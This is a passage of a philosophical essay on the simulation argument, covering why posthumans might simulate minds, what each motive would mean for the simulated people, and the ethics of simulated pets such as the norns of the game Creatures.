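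Enforcement would be harder still if the equipment were small. At the highest estimate of the brain's computing power, simulating all of human history in a year would take about 480 cubic metres of Drexler's sugar-cube computers, roughly the volume of a large house. At the lowest estimate, they would fit in a wardrobe. But the cooling and power supply would be harder to hide, and a posthuman government might watch its citizens far more closely than any human government can, or redesign them so that they never wanted to break the law. A prohibition could therefore work in some civilizations, but it is much less plausible that it would work in practically all of them.

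Posthumans might instead lose interest in ancestor simulations. Bostrom suggests that the simulations might have negligible scientific value to a vastly superior intellect, which might also find many human desires silly. This is the most plausible of his suggestions, because people do outgrow things, and a mind that could work out the causes of the First World War in an instant might see no point in simulating it. But tastes usually change unevenly. Most adults have no interest in toy trains, yet some fill their basements with model railways. Lost interest could explain the second statement only if hardly any posthumans anywhere still wanted to run ancestor simulations.

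Last, Bostrom suggests that posthumans could get pleasure more efficiently by directly stimulating the reward centres of their brains. That might remove the demand for simulations as entertainment, but it wouldn't satisfy a historian who wanted to know what happened or a woman who wanted her great-grandmother back, because neither is seeking pleasure in general.

Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, proposes that fear could stop posthumans from running ancestor simulations, whatever their morals or tastes. Simulated people might build simulations of their own, and the whole stack would run on the finite computers at the bottom. Anyone who might be simulated herself could overload those computers by starting an ancestor simulation, or prompt their owners to switch her world off. Greene examined this danger earlier in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. Harris doesn't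 think that human recklessness about the climate or nuclear weapons is strong evidence that posthumans would ignore the danger. Those cases are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each country does better by refusing to cooperate even though all of them end up worse off, whereas a simulator who refrains protects herself whatever the others do.

Fear could affect every civilization in the same way, which is an advantage over Bostrom's suggestions. But a simulator could reduce the danger and still run simulations. Bostrom points out that she could step in when her simulated people began to use too much computing power. She could also end each history before they built large computers. And the fear is well founded only if some other civilization was not deterred by it. If every civilization had been deterred, nobody would be living in a simulation or in danger, although they would have no way of knowing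 this. Harris gives a cautious civilization a good reason to hold back, but showing that fewer than one in a trillion goes ahead would take much more.

### Why ancestors?

People were asking about motive before Bostrom's paper was in print. In late 2001 members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would extend human life and abilities, discussed a website that presented his draft. On 2 December Samantha Atkins (2001) asked why posthumans would run ancestor simulations. Atkins compared such a simulation to an "overly complex snow-globe" on a posthuman's desk, saw no point in it, and thought it even cruel to its inhabitants. Atkins could imagine some interest in changing details of history to see whether things turned out better, but thought posthumans were more likely to bring back some of the dead and let them lead new lives. Atkins considered the second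 statement the most likely, provided humanity didn't go extinct first.

Bostrom answered the next day that motives were easy to think of, and listed curiosity, art, nostalgia, the wish to act out the life of a historical figure, the study of alternative histories, and a habitat for "diseased or uploaded people" (possibly a slip for "deceased"). He added that posthumans might set up simulations that rewarded good behaviour, so that everyone, unable to be sure of not being in one, had an extra reason to behave well. His argument didn't require him to show that any of these motives was common. Atkins's distaste would support the second statement only if practically every posthuman shared it or obeyed somebody who did.

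Much of Bostrom's list doesn't require ancestors, though, since an artist or someone building a habitat could use invented people. Peter Jenkins, a legal scholar at York University in Canada, looked more closely at the reasons for simulating real history. In *Historical Simulations* (2006), he argues that a future society will very likely be able and motivated to run large numbers of completely realistic historical simulations. A summary he circulated that year lists their uses as reflective nostalgia, historical research, trying out new kinds of artificial intelligence, and keeping a backup of civilization in dangerous times.

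Nostalgia would give posthumans a reason to simulate the past, but perhaps only a small part of it. The literary scholar Svetlana Boym distinguished restorative nostalgia, which aims to rebuild a lost home, from reflective nostalgia, which dwells on the loss. A posthuman who remembered being human in 2040 might want her old street back, with convincing neighbours. She might be satisfied with neighbours who only seemed conscious, and she would have little reason to run a million copies of the street.

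Historical research could require far more simulations. A historian who wanted to know how likely the First World War was could start Europe in 1900 thousands of times, with small differences, and count how often war broke out. If she tried many possible versions of 1900 and only a few led to the world that later records describe, she would also learn something about 1900. So it is too strong to object, as some people do, that a simulation can teach nothing new about the past because the simulator has to put in whatever she already knows. But she would have a reason to simulate conscious people only if her questions required them, and a cruder model of their behaviour might answer many of those questions.

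Backing up civilization is the weakest of Jenkins's reasons for running minds, because a backup doesn't have to run. A civilization that feared destruction could store scans of its members and start them only after the disaster. If it ran the scans before then, as a refuge, the scanned members would live in the civilization's present rather than its past.

Family history may be a better reason than any of these, since it gives each posthuman her own people to simulate. A person has up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back, and other families will care about different ones. But a posthuman interested in one great-grandmother might make only her conscious and fill her village with people simulated just well enough to fool her. Bostrom calculates that most simulated people would live in single-person simulations only if there were about 100 billion times as many of them as full ancestor simulations.

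Posthumans might also find some periods more interesting than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are we so good to simulate* expects civilizations to run a fair number of simulations of the time when their technology took off, because it was a turning point in their history. We may be living close to such a time.

Jenkins predicts that the makers of these simulations would probably stop each one when simulation technology first became widely available, in about 2050, to avoid simulations within simulations. Jenkins also argues that we very probably live in one of these simulations, so planning beyond that date is futile. This is far too confident, because Jenkins assumes that the first two statements are false, that simulators would rather end a history than limit its computers, and that we can date a technology nobody has yet.

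### Bringing back the dead

The revival that Atkins preferred has had serious advocates. In the 1990s the physicist Frank Tipler argued that if the universe ended by collapsing, its last inhabitants would have unlimited computing power. They could then emulate every possible human being, and therefore everyone who had ever lived. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is strong evidence against the collapse Tipler needed. Alexey Turchin, who with colleagues argued that aliens might be simulating us, has proposed a less extravagant method, in which a future artificial intelligence would collect DNA, archives, photographs and people's memories of one another, and run a simulation of the past that fitted all of it.

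Revival would not necessarily make it more likely that we live in a simulation. If the great-grandmother wakes up in the future and learns what has happened to her, her experiences are no longer like ours, so she adds to f_sim only if the simulator first reruns her life. A rerun may be necessary, because the only known ways to give a brain an adult's memories and habits are to copy a brain that already has them or to let it acquire them by living.

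On the mailing list, Damien pointed out that simulators with Tipler's aims would want to improve on the past, so they would be very unlikely to produce a world exactly like this one. Bostrom (2001) replied that anyone who accepted this and still thought we lived in a simulation should mostly suppose that posthumans run worlds similar to ours.

Whether the woman who wakes up is really the great-grandmother depends partly on how much of her the records preserve. A human brain has about 4 × 10^14 synapses. Even at one bit each, they hold about 50,000 times as much information as a gigabyte of letters, photographs and DNA. The real gap is smaller, because much of her brain's wiring was the same as everyone else's. But hardly any record would reveal what she thought about while peeling potatoes, and a huge number of different women would fit everything her family knows.

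Running history forward from a good starting point would not recreate the people who really lived. Which child a couple has depends on which of many millions of sperm reaches the egg, so a moment's delay can produce a different child. After a few generations, a simulated village would contain nobody who had really lived there. The simulator could keep adjusting events until they matched the records, but this would guarantee a match only where records exist.

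Some people who hope for revival say that a mind is your great-grandmother if it fits everything we know about her and sincerely believes it is her. This is hard to accept as it stands, because a simulator could make two great-grandmothers who both fit her letters, one who secretly loved the schoolmaster and one who couldn't bear him. They can't both be right about the past, and being sincere doesn't make either of them right. Tipler's plan to make every possible person would ensure that one of them matches her, but it would also create all the others.

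A more promising defence draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and character, and that this comes in degrees. On this view, a reconstruction of somebody who left thousands of hours of recordings might preserve much of what mattered about that person, while a reconstruction of a peasant known only from one line in a parish register would be a new person with the peasant's name. Even the first case is open to the objection that a real memory has to come from the event it records, which a simulator's correct guess does not.

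### Guessing what posthumans want

All these motives are human, and posthumans may not share them. Hal Finney (2001), another member of the mailing list, thought it hard to reach concrete conclusions when we know so little about what would motivate such powerful descendants. Bostrom wrote there that simulators' interests are hard to predict. In 2026 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asked why we should be entitled to any prior views about simulators' aims, or even to assume that simulators exist, since random fluctuations of matter could have produced the computer running the simulation.

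The motives people propose also seem to follow how computers are used in their own time. Jenkins, writing when online role-playing games were booming, listed them among the paper's keywords. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) supposes that a simulated world might exist to train minds for work outside it, an idea it takes from engineers who train robots in simulation. If each proposal reflects the decade it was made in, none is much of a guide to a civilization a million years older than ours.

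But this doubt doesn't support the second statement. If we can't predict what posthumans want, we can't predict that practically all of them will want to leave their ancestors alone. The doubt does affect how we use the formula. In the worked example, f_I was 0.001, which gave an f_sim of 91%. Suppose instead that we think it equally likely that no posthumans anywhere are interested and that one civilization in 500 is. The average f_I is still 0.001, but f_sim is now either zero or 20/21, which averages to about 48%. Uncertainty about whether civilizations converge therefore matters much more than the exact number of simulations.

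In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer Kipping reasons similarly. He merges Bostrom's first two statements into a single hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and gives it the same initial probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. Even on the second hypothesis one civilization is real, so the probability that we are simulated is slightly below 50%. That result depends heavily on the even split. In 2003 Bostrom divided his confidence roughly equally among the three statements, which puts the probability that we are simulated at about a third. He now says only that the probability is "substantial" and declines to give a number.

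Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues for a much higher probability that we are simulated, based on the number of simulations we should expect. Suppose we think that, if we are not simulated, there is a 1% chance that our descendants will run a million ancestor simulations. The expected number is then 10,000 for every real history, and on this reasoning we are far more likely to be in one of them than in the real one. Someone who finds that incredible can lower the 1%, since it was an estimate about the future made before considering the argument.

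The same writers disagree about what we should conclude if humans ever run an ancestor simulation. Bostrom thinks it would be strong evidence against the first two statements, and that we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation. Kipping agrees that it would make this very probable. Thomas rejects the common view that finding many simulations running must have this effect. Harris thinks it could even be evidence that we are not simulated, because if our simulators would have stopped us from building such a simulation, our success would suggest that we have no simulators.

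## Motives for running simulations and what each means for the minds inside

A simulated village of 1900 might belong to a historian, to a tourist who wants to dance at its harvest festival, or to a company that sells tickets to the festival. The same villagers would have very different lives under each owner. The historian would let a famine continue, because sending food would spoil her results. The tourist might switch the village off the morning after the dance. The company would keep it running as long as tickets sold, and might hold the festival every night.

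Most of the reasons writers give for simulating minds fall under five motives: knowledge, forecasting, entertainment, profit and benevolence. Posthumans might also want company, or want to hurt somebody or threaten to. Knowledge here means understanding how something works or what happened, while forecasting means predicting something that will affect what the simulator does next. The table shows what each motive would probably lead a simulator to do if it were her only one.

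| Motive | Who lives inside | Detail | Duration | Number of runs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Typical members of the society under study | High wherever it could affect the answer | Years to centuries | A few to many thousands | The simulator leaves them alone, whatever happens |
| Forecasting | People whose choices settle the outcome, plus a sketchy public | As low as accuracy permits | Until the outcome is clear | Thousands or far more | Indifference |
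| Entertainment and role-play | Famous, attractive or dramatic people | High near the player, low elsewhere | A night to a lifetime | At least one per player | Whatever the player enjoys |
| Profit | Productive workers, or anyone customers will pay to meet | Whatever sells | While income exceeds cost | As many as the market will bear | As staff or as stock |
| Benevolence | The dead, or new people who would enjoy living | Complete minds | Indefinitely | Once per person, or as many as resources allow | Good |

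Motives can also combine. A company that sells forecasts has the same reasons as other forecasters to limit the detail in its simulations, and it also has a commercial reason to end them when they stop bringing in money.

### Reasoning from today's simulations

Nobody has seen a posthuman's simulation, so any table of motives involves a lot of guesswork. To make the guesses less arbitrary, the economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, looked at the simulations people create now and their reasons for creating them, and supposed that our descendants' would be broadly similar. He expected the mixture to change in ways nobody can anticipate, but thought the analogy would still be a rough guide.

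Hanson's analogy covers stories, plays, films and role-playing as well as computer models. People create some of these to learn, but far more for fun. He therefore expected some historical simulations to be run for research and "perhaps the vast majority" for storytelling and entertainment.

His main example is a party at the turn of the millennium that somebody in the future wants to attend, perhaps as a famous film actor. The simulation needs to last only one night and include only the people in the building and the few others the guests can see from it. If the visitor gets bored and goes into the city, the simulator may erase the other guests and simulate people in the street instead. If the visitor leaves the simulation early, it may end for everyone else too.

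The other guests have no reason to save for retirement or send money to the poor in Ethiopia, because they will never retire and their simulation contains no Ethiopia. If they want to live as long as possible, they should keep the visitor amused and indoors. Hanson argues that many kinds of simulation would give us similar incentives, though he doesn't claim that we are at this particular party. He concludes that anyone who might be simulated should live more for today, take part in pivotal events, be entertaining, and keep famous people happy, since visitors may prefer to play them.

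Hanson recommends being funny, violent, sexy, pathetic or heroic, which suggests that the people most worth watching would last longest in an entertainment simulation. He adds that becoming a martyr might even be good for you, because other descendants might then want to simulate you as well. However, each new simulation would presumably include the martyrdom. Someone who lived a quiet, contented life would avoid that repeated suffering, but the simulator might soon stop simulating her.

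Characters in films and games feel nothing, and audiences enjoy them anyway. So today's entertainment is evidence that people will go on inventing enormous numbers of characters, but also, though Hanson doesn't draw this implication, that most of those characters will not be conscious. The philosopher Bradford Saad, who carried out the expert survey with Caviola, makes a similar distinction. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) thinks it more than 90% likely that, unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts progress, people will run thousands of social simulations within a century for research, entertainment or economic purposes, each modeling at least tens of thousands of minds.

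Saad is much less sure about consciousness. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, and about a 75% chance that people will run thousands of them if they do, which implies an overall chance of about 45%. Even if conscious simulated minds came to outnumber humans, he would expect most large simulations to contain none. He also thinks that, if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, there is a 40% chance that people will run conscious minds on a large scale without believing they are conscious. Even kind people would then see no reason to avoid harming them.

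Our world would make rather poor entertainment, but the dullness of most lives is only weak evidence that it wasn't simulated for that purpose. The forum post *Our Reality* points out that history's plotlines break off, its atrocities are uncensored, and most of us have dull roles, although people who play games set in the past prefer to be kings. Turchin and colleagues also think most lives are too boring for a good game, but they allow that a player might take control of a person only now and then. Some existing games are about ordinary work such as farming, and a posthuman who had never needed to work might want to spend a day working in an office.

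Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, argue that someone who only wanted a place for intelligent beings to meet would choose laws of physics that took little computing power to simulate. Our physics would in principle allow a kilogram of matter to perform about 10^50 operations per second, so a computer that weighed as much as a brain could run more than 10^34 brains. A designer trying to save computing power would be unlikely to allow that. But this argument counts only against simulators who invent their own physics. A simulated party set in the year 2000 has to appear to follow the physics of the year 2000, and the simulator can leave the finer details uncomputed until a guest starts doing experiments.

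### Knowledge

A simulator who wants knowledge needs a more accurate simulation. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard expect simulators with serious purposes to copy the physics of their own world, because an advanced society depends heavily on its technology. A simulated society with different physics would soon develop differently, and the simulator would learn little about her own history from it.

Copying real physics may also make each run take a lot of computing power. Bostrom assumes that simulating a person's surroundings adds almost no computation, because the senses take in so few bits per second. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard object that this counts only the size of the result and ignores the work of computing it. By the same reasoning, chess would be easy to solve, because a game can end in only three ways. They conclude, as Bostrom does, that a practical simulation would have to vary its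 level of detail. Hanson notes that engineers already do something similar when they simulate a vibrating aircraft wing in finer detail where it bends most.

The research question determines how long a simulation runs and whom it contains. Saad suggests simulating whole populations to learn how moral and political values change over time, for instance whether a religious society copes with disasters better than a secular one. That might take centuries of simulated time and a complete cross-section of people. By contrast, Turchin and colleagues think that aliens studying how civilizations like ours survive or fail could start the simulation at the beginning of the twentieth century and stop it about 150 years later, when the most critical choices are over. That simulation would not include anyone who died before 1900, though its inhabitants would have records of them.

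A researcher has reasons not to interfere with her simulation. If she cures an epidemic, she no longer learns how the society would have dealt with it. She also can't ask her subjects for consent without telling them they are in a simulation, which might change how they behave. Naturalists similarly film starving cubs without feeding them, though unlike the researcher, they didn't create the animals they watch.

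Saad points out that simulation could also make some experiments kinder. Instead of testing a drug on animals or patients, a researcher might use simulated counterparts that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. These counterparts wouldn't help her study grief, because the unconscious ones would not feel it and the others would not react to a death as we do.

### Forecasting

A forecaster cares about an outcome and may need a great many runs to estimate its probability. Saad's example is a simulator who runs many variations of the twenty-first century and counts how often nuclear war breaks out. If the true probability of war is p and she runs n independent histories, the typical error in her estimate is

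√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 50%, 2,500 runs give a typical error of one percentage point. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, so she needs 250,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point. Rare outcomes require even more, since something that happens in one history in a million would turn up only about a hundred times in 100 million runs. But each further improvement is worth less to her, so at some point she will stop.

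*Our Reality* argues that we probably live in a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", the standard example of a superintelligent machine that pursues a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, without regard for anything else. As the machine spreads through space, it may meet superintelligences built by other species. To predict what they will be like and decide how many resources to put into weapons, it simulates many young civilizations. It stops each simulation when the civilization builds a superintelligence, because simulating the rival itself would take a lot of resources and possibly be dangerous.

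In a simulation run for that purpose, most of history and most of the distant universe would be fake, and many apparent people might not be conscious. The machine would neither enjoy our suffering nor do anything to prevent it. One commenter objected that a machine with good values would want the same information about its neighbours, so we can't tell from the motive whether the simulator is indifferent. A well-meaning forecaster might at least fake as much of the suffering as possible without spoiling the forecast.

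Another commenter raised a more serious objection, that engineers who simulate cars do not simulate every molecule. As with the historian's questions about the First World War, a cruder model might be enough, perhaps one without any conscious people, and the machine could then run many more histories with the same computing power. A forecaster would therefore include conscious minds only if nothing simpler predicted people's decisions well enough. Some questions may require conscious minds. A leader's decision about whether to launch missiles could depend on a memory or a bad night's sleep, and it is hard to say how much of the leader's mind a model could leave out and still predict the decision.

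### Profit

Evangelos Katsamakas, a business scholar at Fordham University, thinks anyone who creates a simulated universe must have a business justification. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (Katsamakas, 2023) describes three models. In the first, an organisation runs the simulation as an internal project to solve its own problem. In the second, it sells access as a service, for a fee or a subscription, perhaps with a free basic version. In the third, it runs a platform where outside developers can add content for users. An operator might begin with a project and later turn it into a service or a platform.

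These models would affect the minds inside differently. A project ends when the organisation has its results, and Katsamakas expects the organisation to keep the running time down. A service could last as long as people subscribed, and an operator that sold several versions might run the same villagers in each, such as a peaceful edition and a violent one. On a platform, strangers could also change the villagers' lives by writing new events for their world. Under any of the models, a dissatisfied operator could shut the simulation down, restart it with different rules, or use the computer for something else.

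Katsamakas says that even wealthy individuals would need an economic incentive to run simulations. This is too strong, since people spend fortunes on yachts and gardens that earn nothing. He replies, in effect, that a civilization that still wants to grow will use its resources as productively as it can, but its members could still have hobbies. He also suggests that simulating our universe for fifteen billion years would be an unproductive use of time, which might be evidence that we aren't in a company's simulation. That follows only if a simulated year takes the simulator a year to run. A fast enough computer could simulate all fifteen billion years in an afternoon, or the simulation could start in 1900 with an invented past.

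Simulators could also create minds for their labor. In one of Saad's scenarios, brain emulations arrive in 2090 and soon do most intellectual work, because they run faster than human brains at low cost. Their employers keep them in virtual surroundings, which are safer and less expensive than robot bodies. Some places ban the practice for ethical reasons or to protect human jobs, but they lose business to places that don't, and opposition gradually fades.

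In an interview by Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says that most emulations in such an economy will be copies descended from the few hundred humans who are most productive in it. If 300 people supplied a workforce of three billion, each would have ten million copies. An employer could start a fresh copy in the morning and delete it at night. The employer would have some reason to keep its workers cheerful if that made them more productive, but none to keep them running once the work was finished.

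### Benevolence

A benevolent simulator would run minds because their lives would be good for them. Saad thinks much of the future's expected positive value lies in scenarios with large virtual paradises. Digital minds would probably take fewer resources to create than biological ones and could process far more information, so if they can have experiences, the same resources might support many more good ones. The simulator could also adapt their world more easily to what they wanted. A simulator with this motive would have reason to run as many minds as possible for as long as possible, though most of them need not resemble us.

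Reviving the dead would instead require simulating particular people. Turchin and colleagues think one correct run could be enough, after which everyone in it would wake up in a better world. A benevolent machine might also run enormous numbers of happy minds to protect people from malicious machines. Suppose a malicious machine runs one copy of a woman in misery, and a benevolent one runs a million exact copies of her in comfort. A copy that didn't yet know its fate could then be confident it would be comfortable. Turchin and colleagues doubt that the plan is feasible or desirable. Even if it worked, the copy in misery would suffer as much as before.

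Good intentions can also lead a simulator to create bad lives. Saad suggests that before committing to one grand future, a civilization could simulate its options to look for drawbacks it had overlooked. If the simulated people were conscious, those in a bad future would have to live through it so that others could avoid it. Despite her benevolent aim, the simulator would treat these people much as a forecaster would.

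### Shadow-people and single-mind simulations

Whatever the motive, a simulator can save computing power by leaving out most of the minds. Bostrom considers simulations that include only a small group of people, or even one person, in full. Everyone else is a "shadow-person", simulated just well enough that the real inhabitants notice nothing suspicious. He calls a simulation with a single real mind a "me-simulation". Hanson writes that a simulator could fill in the other people by replaying records from earlier simulations, generating behaviour from statistics, or, for crowds, using simple programs that mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly once did.

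In a me-simulation, a simulator could easily fake strangers in a crowd, but would find it harder to fake the subject's husband of forty years. Bostrom says it is unclear how much less computing power shadow-people would need than real ones, and that anything that behaved exactly like a human might have to be conscious. In that case the husband would be conscious, and the simulation would contain at least two minds. Bostrom also mentions that a simulator could skip parts of a person's life and fill the gaps with false memories. The husband might then be simulated only at breakfast and dinner, and sincerely describe a day at work that never happened.

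An ancestor simulation of all human history contains about 100 billion people, and a me-simulation contains one. Me-simulations would therefore contain most simulated people only if they outnumbered ancestor simulations by more than Bostrom's ratio of 100 billion to one. If simulators ran one ancestor simulation and a billion me-simulations, practically every simulation would be a me-simulation, but 99% of simulated people would still live in the ancestor simulation.

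Me-simulations would also need much less computing power, which makes the ratio less absurd. If shadow-people and scenery took no computing power, 100 billion me-simulations would need no more than one ancestor simulation. Simulators would then have to give only slightly more than half of their total computing power to me-simulations for most simulated people to live in them. But scenery does take computing power, and each me-simulation needs its own, while the people in an ancestor simulation share one world. If the shadow-people and scenery took nine times as much computing power as the one real mind, simulators would have to use ten times as much on me-simulations as on ancestor simulations for each kind to contain the same number of people.

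A forecaster who wants to learn whether a civilization survives might simulate only some people in full. Turchin and colleagues suggest that these could be the people who might affect the outcome, such as the roughly 1,000 who work on preventing global catastrophes. Everyone else would be a shadow-person, simulated in detail only when one of the thousand was around.

### Counting simulators, runs and minds

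If most simulators want entertainment, it doesn't follow that most simulated minds exist for entertainment. The number of minds that a motive produces is

simulators with the motive × runs per simulator × conscious minds per run

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 simulators are partygoers, who each hold 100 parties with 50 conscious guests per party. The remaining simulator is a forecaster, who runs a million histories and fully simulates 1,000 people in each.

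| | Partygoers | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | 999 | 1 |
| Runs per simulator | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Conscious minds per run | 50 | 1,000 |
| Conscious minds in total | 4,995,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The forecaster makes up 0.1% of the simulators but carries out about 91% of the runs and creates 99.5% of the minds. The forecaster's share is even larger if we count time lived. If a party lasts eight hours and a forecast thirty years, the party guests account for less than a five-millionth of all the experience. A survey of the simulators would therefore wrongly suggest that most simulated people live at parties.

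The result depends on how many runs the forecaster needs and whether her model must include conscious people. If she needs only 2,500 runs, which give an error of about one percentage point, she creates 2.5 million minds, a third of the total. If a model without conscious people predicts just as well, she creates none, and all the simulated minds are those at parties. Similarly, even if simulators who want large numbers of victims are very rare, one of them could create more minds than all the other simulators together.

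Turchin and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to estimate how many simulations would be run for each purpose. They think a machine that simulated people to work out what humans value would need only a few runs. Simulations that produce training data for new AI systems would probably also be few, since each would produce a lot of data. Reviving the dead might take one. They expect many simulations for solving the Fermi paradox and, extrapolating from today's films, games and books, suggest that most future simulations will be for entertainment. They give no figures for these last two purposes.

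Their largest estimate, "perhaps trillions", is for simulations of the first superintelligent machines. Gathering statistics would rarely require so many. The idea is that a benevolent machine would simulate every kind of dangerous machine so often that a real one could never rule out being in a simulation, and would be afraid to harm anybody in case its simulator was watching. This takes many simulations because the bluff must work on all possible dangerous machines.

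These estimates count simulation runs, so a revival of all 100 billion humans who have ever lived would count the same as a game with one conscious character. Turchin and colleagues expect simulations centred on one person to be among the most common, and that could be right even if hardly any simulated people lived in them. They also acknowledge that their figures are guesses. The trillions depend on one plan to frighten machines, and posthumans might not think of it or it might not work.

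### Would posthumans share these tastes?

Hanson's method assumes that posthumans will want roughly what we want, which they may not. Hanson later used the method to reach a more sceptical conclusion. In *Sim Argument Confidence* (Hanson, 2020), he observes that we spend very little time simulating typical farmers or foragers. The world's population roughly halves with each thousand years we go back through the farming era, but he judges that our interest in stories and games about those times falls much faster. Posthumans might likewise spend little time simulating people like us.

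A reader replied with Google search figures in which ancient Rome, Egypt and Greece were about as popular as the Renaissance and the First World War. The Middle Ages were three times as popular, and the Second World War ten times. So interest doesn't decline smoothly with distance in time, and some periods stay popular for thousands of years. But the figures are for famous periods and events, and Hanson was writing about ordinary people, whom posthumans might leave out even if they simulated the famous people around them.

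Hanson also expects our descendants to adapt to their environment until they are quite unlike us, and then to spend less on games and prefer characters like themselves. When Horgan asked where an artificial mind would get its desires, Hanson answered that brain emulations would inherit mostly the human range of desires from the brains they copied. Both could be true if the first emulations kept human tastes and their distant successors lost them.

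Economic conditions might limit simulations run for entertainment even if tastes stayed the same. Hanson supposes that future beings may have barely enough income to keep running. A conscious character that cost nearly as much to run as a citizen would then be a great luxury. The planet-sized computer could run 10^25 human brains, but if 10^25 citizens lived on it, each would have only enough computing power to run her own brain. She could still play games with unconscious characters. But a civilization that limited its population, or in which a few members owned most of the computers, could have plenty of conscious characters.

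Forecasting depends much less on human tastes than entertainment does. Almost any being with goals has some use for predictions about rivals and disasters, even if it can't understand human entertainment. So if posthumans are very unlike us, forecasting is probably more common relative to entertainment. But a forecaster has no use for consciousness as such. Of the five motives, only benevolence requires conscious minds, because an unconscious villager can serve in a game or a factory, and perhaps in a forecast, but cannot benefit from living in paradise.

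## Simulated pets and other kept minds

A simulated dog that isn't conscious can't enjoy a walk, and this may matter to its owner. Some owners would settle for a convincing imitation, but others would want the dog to feel real pleasure at seeing them. The wish for company could therefore lead a posthuman to make conscious minds on purpose.

A pet is a being that depends on its owner, who keeps it for company or pleasure. A master keeps a servant for its work, and a researcher keeps a subject to learn from it. Parents enjoy the company of a dependent child, but they are meant to raise it to live without them, whereas owners don't expect a pet to become independent. The same animal can fill more than one of these roles, as a guide dog does.

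### Dogs, dead dogs and people

A simulated dog would take little computing power. A dog has roughly two billion neurons. If each takes as much computation as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse neuron, the whole brain would need between 6 × 10^14 and 8 × 10^15 operations per second. Drexler's sugar-cube computer could simulate more than a hundred thousand such dogs. But an owner would probably want only a few, because pets take up attention.

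Nobody can make such a dog yet. The closest things shown publicly in 2025 and 2026 were virtual flies from Eon Systems and various hobbyists. Nothing suggests that these flies feel anything.

An owner might instead want a particular dog back after it has died. Software can already turn her photographs of it into a video, or her stories about it into a chatbot that answers as the dog. Nothing suggests that these copies feel anything either. Like the great-grandmother's diary, the photographs and stories contain far too little information to reconstruct a brain.

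A posthuman who had scanned her dog's brain could make a much better copy. She could check whether it remembered which cupboard the biscuits were in. The copy would keep her company whether or not it was the same dog, but the dead dog could benefit only if it was. She might be tempted to restart the copy whenever it behaved differently from the dog she remembered.

The hardest case is a mind as capable as ours, kept by a being as far above it as we are above dogs. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, start from the premise that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. A simulated woman with an ordinary human mind need not differ in any relevant way from other women. Her owner's superior intellect might entitle the owner to more consideration, but it wouldn't reduce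 the consideration she deserves or justify treating her as a pet.

The woman also has more to lose than a dog does, because she can understand that somebody owns her. Her owner could avoid her objections by never telling her, but she would then plan a career or a family in a world that her owner might switch off next week.

### Norns

People have already grown fond of simulated animals with something like a brain. In 1996 the British company Millennium Interactive launched *Creatures*, a computer game in which players hatch, teach and breed small two-legged animals called norns. According to a technical paper on the game (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996), each norn has about 1,000 simulated neurons with roughly 5,000 connections between them. Sixteen of these neurons stand for actions, such as walking west, and the norn performs the action whose neuron is most active. Its eyesight is very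 crude. When a ball is in front of the norn, a neuron that stands for balls switches on.

Players teach a norn by stroking or slapping it with a cursor shaped like a hand. The program represents hunger, pain and other drives as levels of simulated chemicals. Anything that raises a drive also produces a chemical called Punishment, which strengthens the connections that discourage whatever the norn has just done. Anything that lowers a drive produces Reward. Lowering a drive already at zero has no effect, so norns learn to eat when hungry and not when full. Around 320 genes control all this, and young norns inherit a mixture of their parents' genes with occasional mutations.

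A norn has more neurons than the worm C. elegans, which has 302, but a norn's neurons are far simpler than living cells. Its Punishment level is a number in a computer's memory. An emulated brain would also consist of numbers, so this alone doesn't prove that slapping a norn is harmless. But there is little reason to think that norns feel anything, because a norn, unlike an emulation, doesn't copy the detailed workings of a brain that feels pain.

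Grand and colleagues did not claim that their norns were alive, and they found it hard to tell how much of the norns' social behaviour was genuine and how much observers were reading into it. Grand later said that he was happy to call norns alive because they reproduce and metabolize, according to *Creatures*, a Stanford web page about the game. But bacteria also reproduce and metabolize, and few people think that we can wrong them.

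Players became attached to norns anyway. *Nine hours to live in Eden* (Sharples, 1998), a newspaper review of the sequel, describes feeling urgently responsible for a newly hatched norn, talking to the screen, and dreaming about the game that night. Sharples, a professor of educational technology, called the game an experiment in the ethics of artificial life. He did not expect it to remain a charming utopia with a million adolescents playing parent and God.

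That year a player known as the AntiNorn was running a website called Tortured Norns, which showed pictures of abused norns and let visitors download the norns themselves. According to the Creatures Wiki, the first norn offered was called Slave. She had a genetic alcohol problem and a high level of a toxin in her blood, and had learned to call the player's hand "God".

The Magnet's *The Norn Torturer* reprints a 1998 interview in which the AntiNorn said he had started his site to see how other players would react. He admitted that he enjoyed torturing norns, though he also enjoyed breeding them and nursing them back to health. He received death threats, including one that described in detail how the sender would chain him to a wall and starve him. He said most came from children aged 12 to 16. Another player collected 60 signatures on a petition to remove his site from a ring of linked fan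 pages. Others formed a group called Equal Rights For Norns.

If norns feel nothing, the AntiNorn did not wrong any of them, and the remaining objection is that he might have harmed people. The Creatures Wiki reports that a minority of players worried less about norns than about whether tormenting them would make children crueller to real animals. Immanuel Kant similarly thought that people who were cruel to dogs would become hard towards other people. This could be true of norns, but the dispute provides no evidence for it. People who loved norns threatened the AntiNorn, which was the clearest cruelty in the dispute towards a being that could certainly suffer.

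Some players downloaded tortured norns and restored them to health. But each player who downloaded Slave started another sick norn, which would have added to the suffering if norns could feel. Curing that copy did nothing for the original on the AntiNorn's computer. The AntiNorn also boasted that players had unwittingly bred from Slave and produced drunken offspring.

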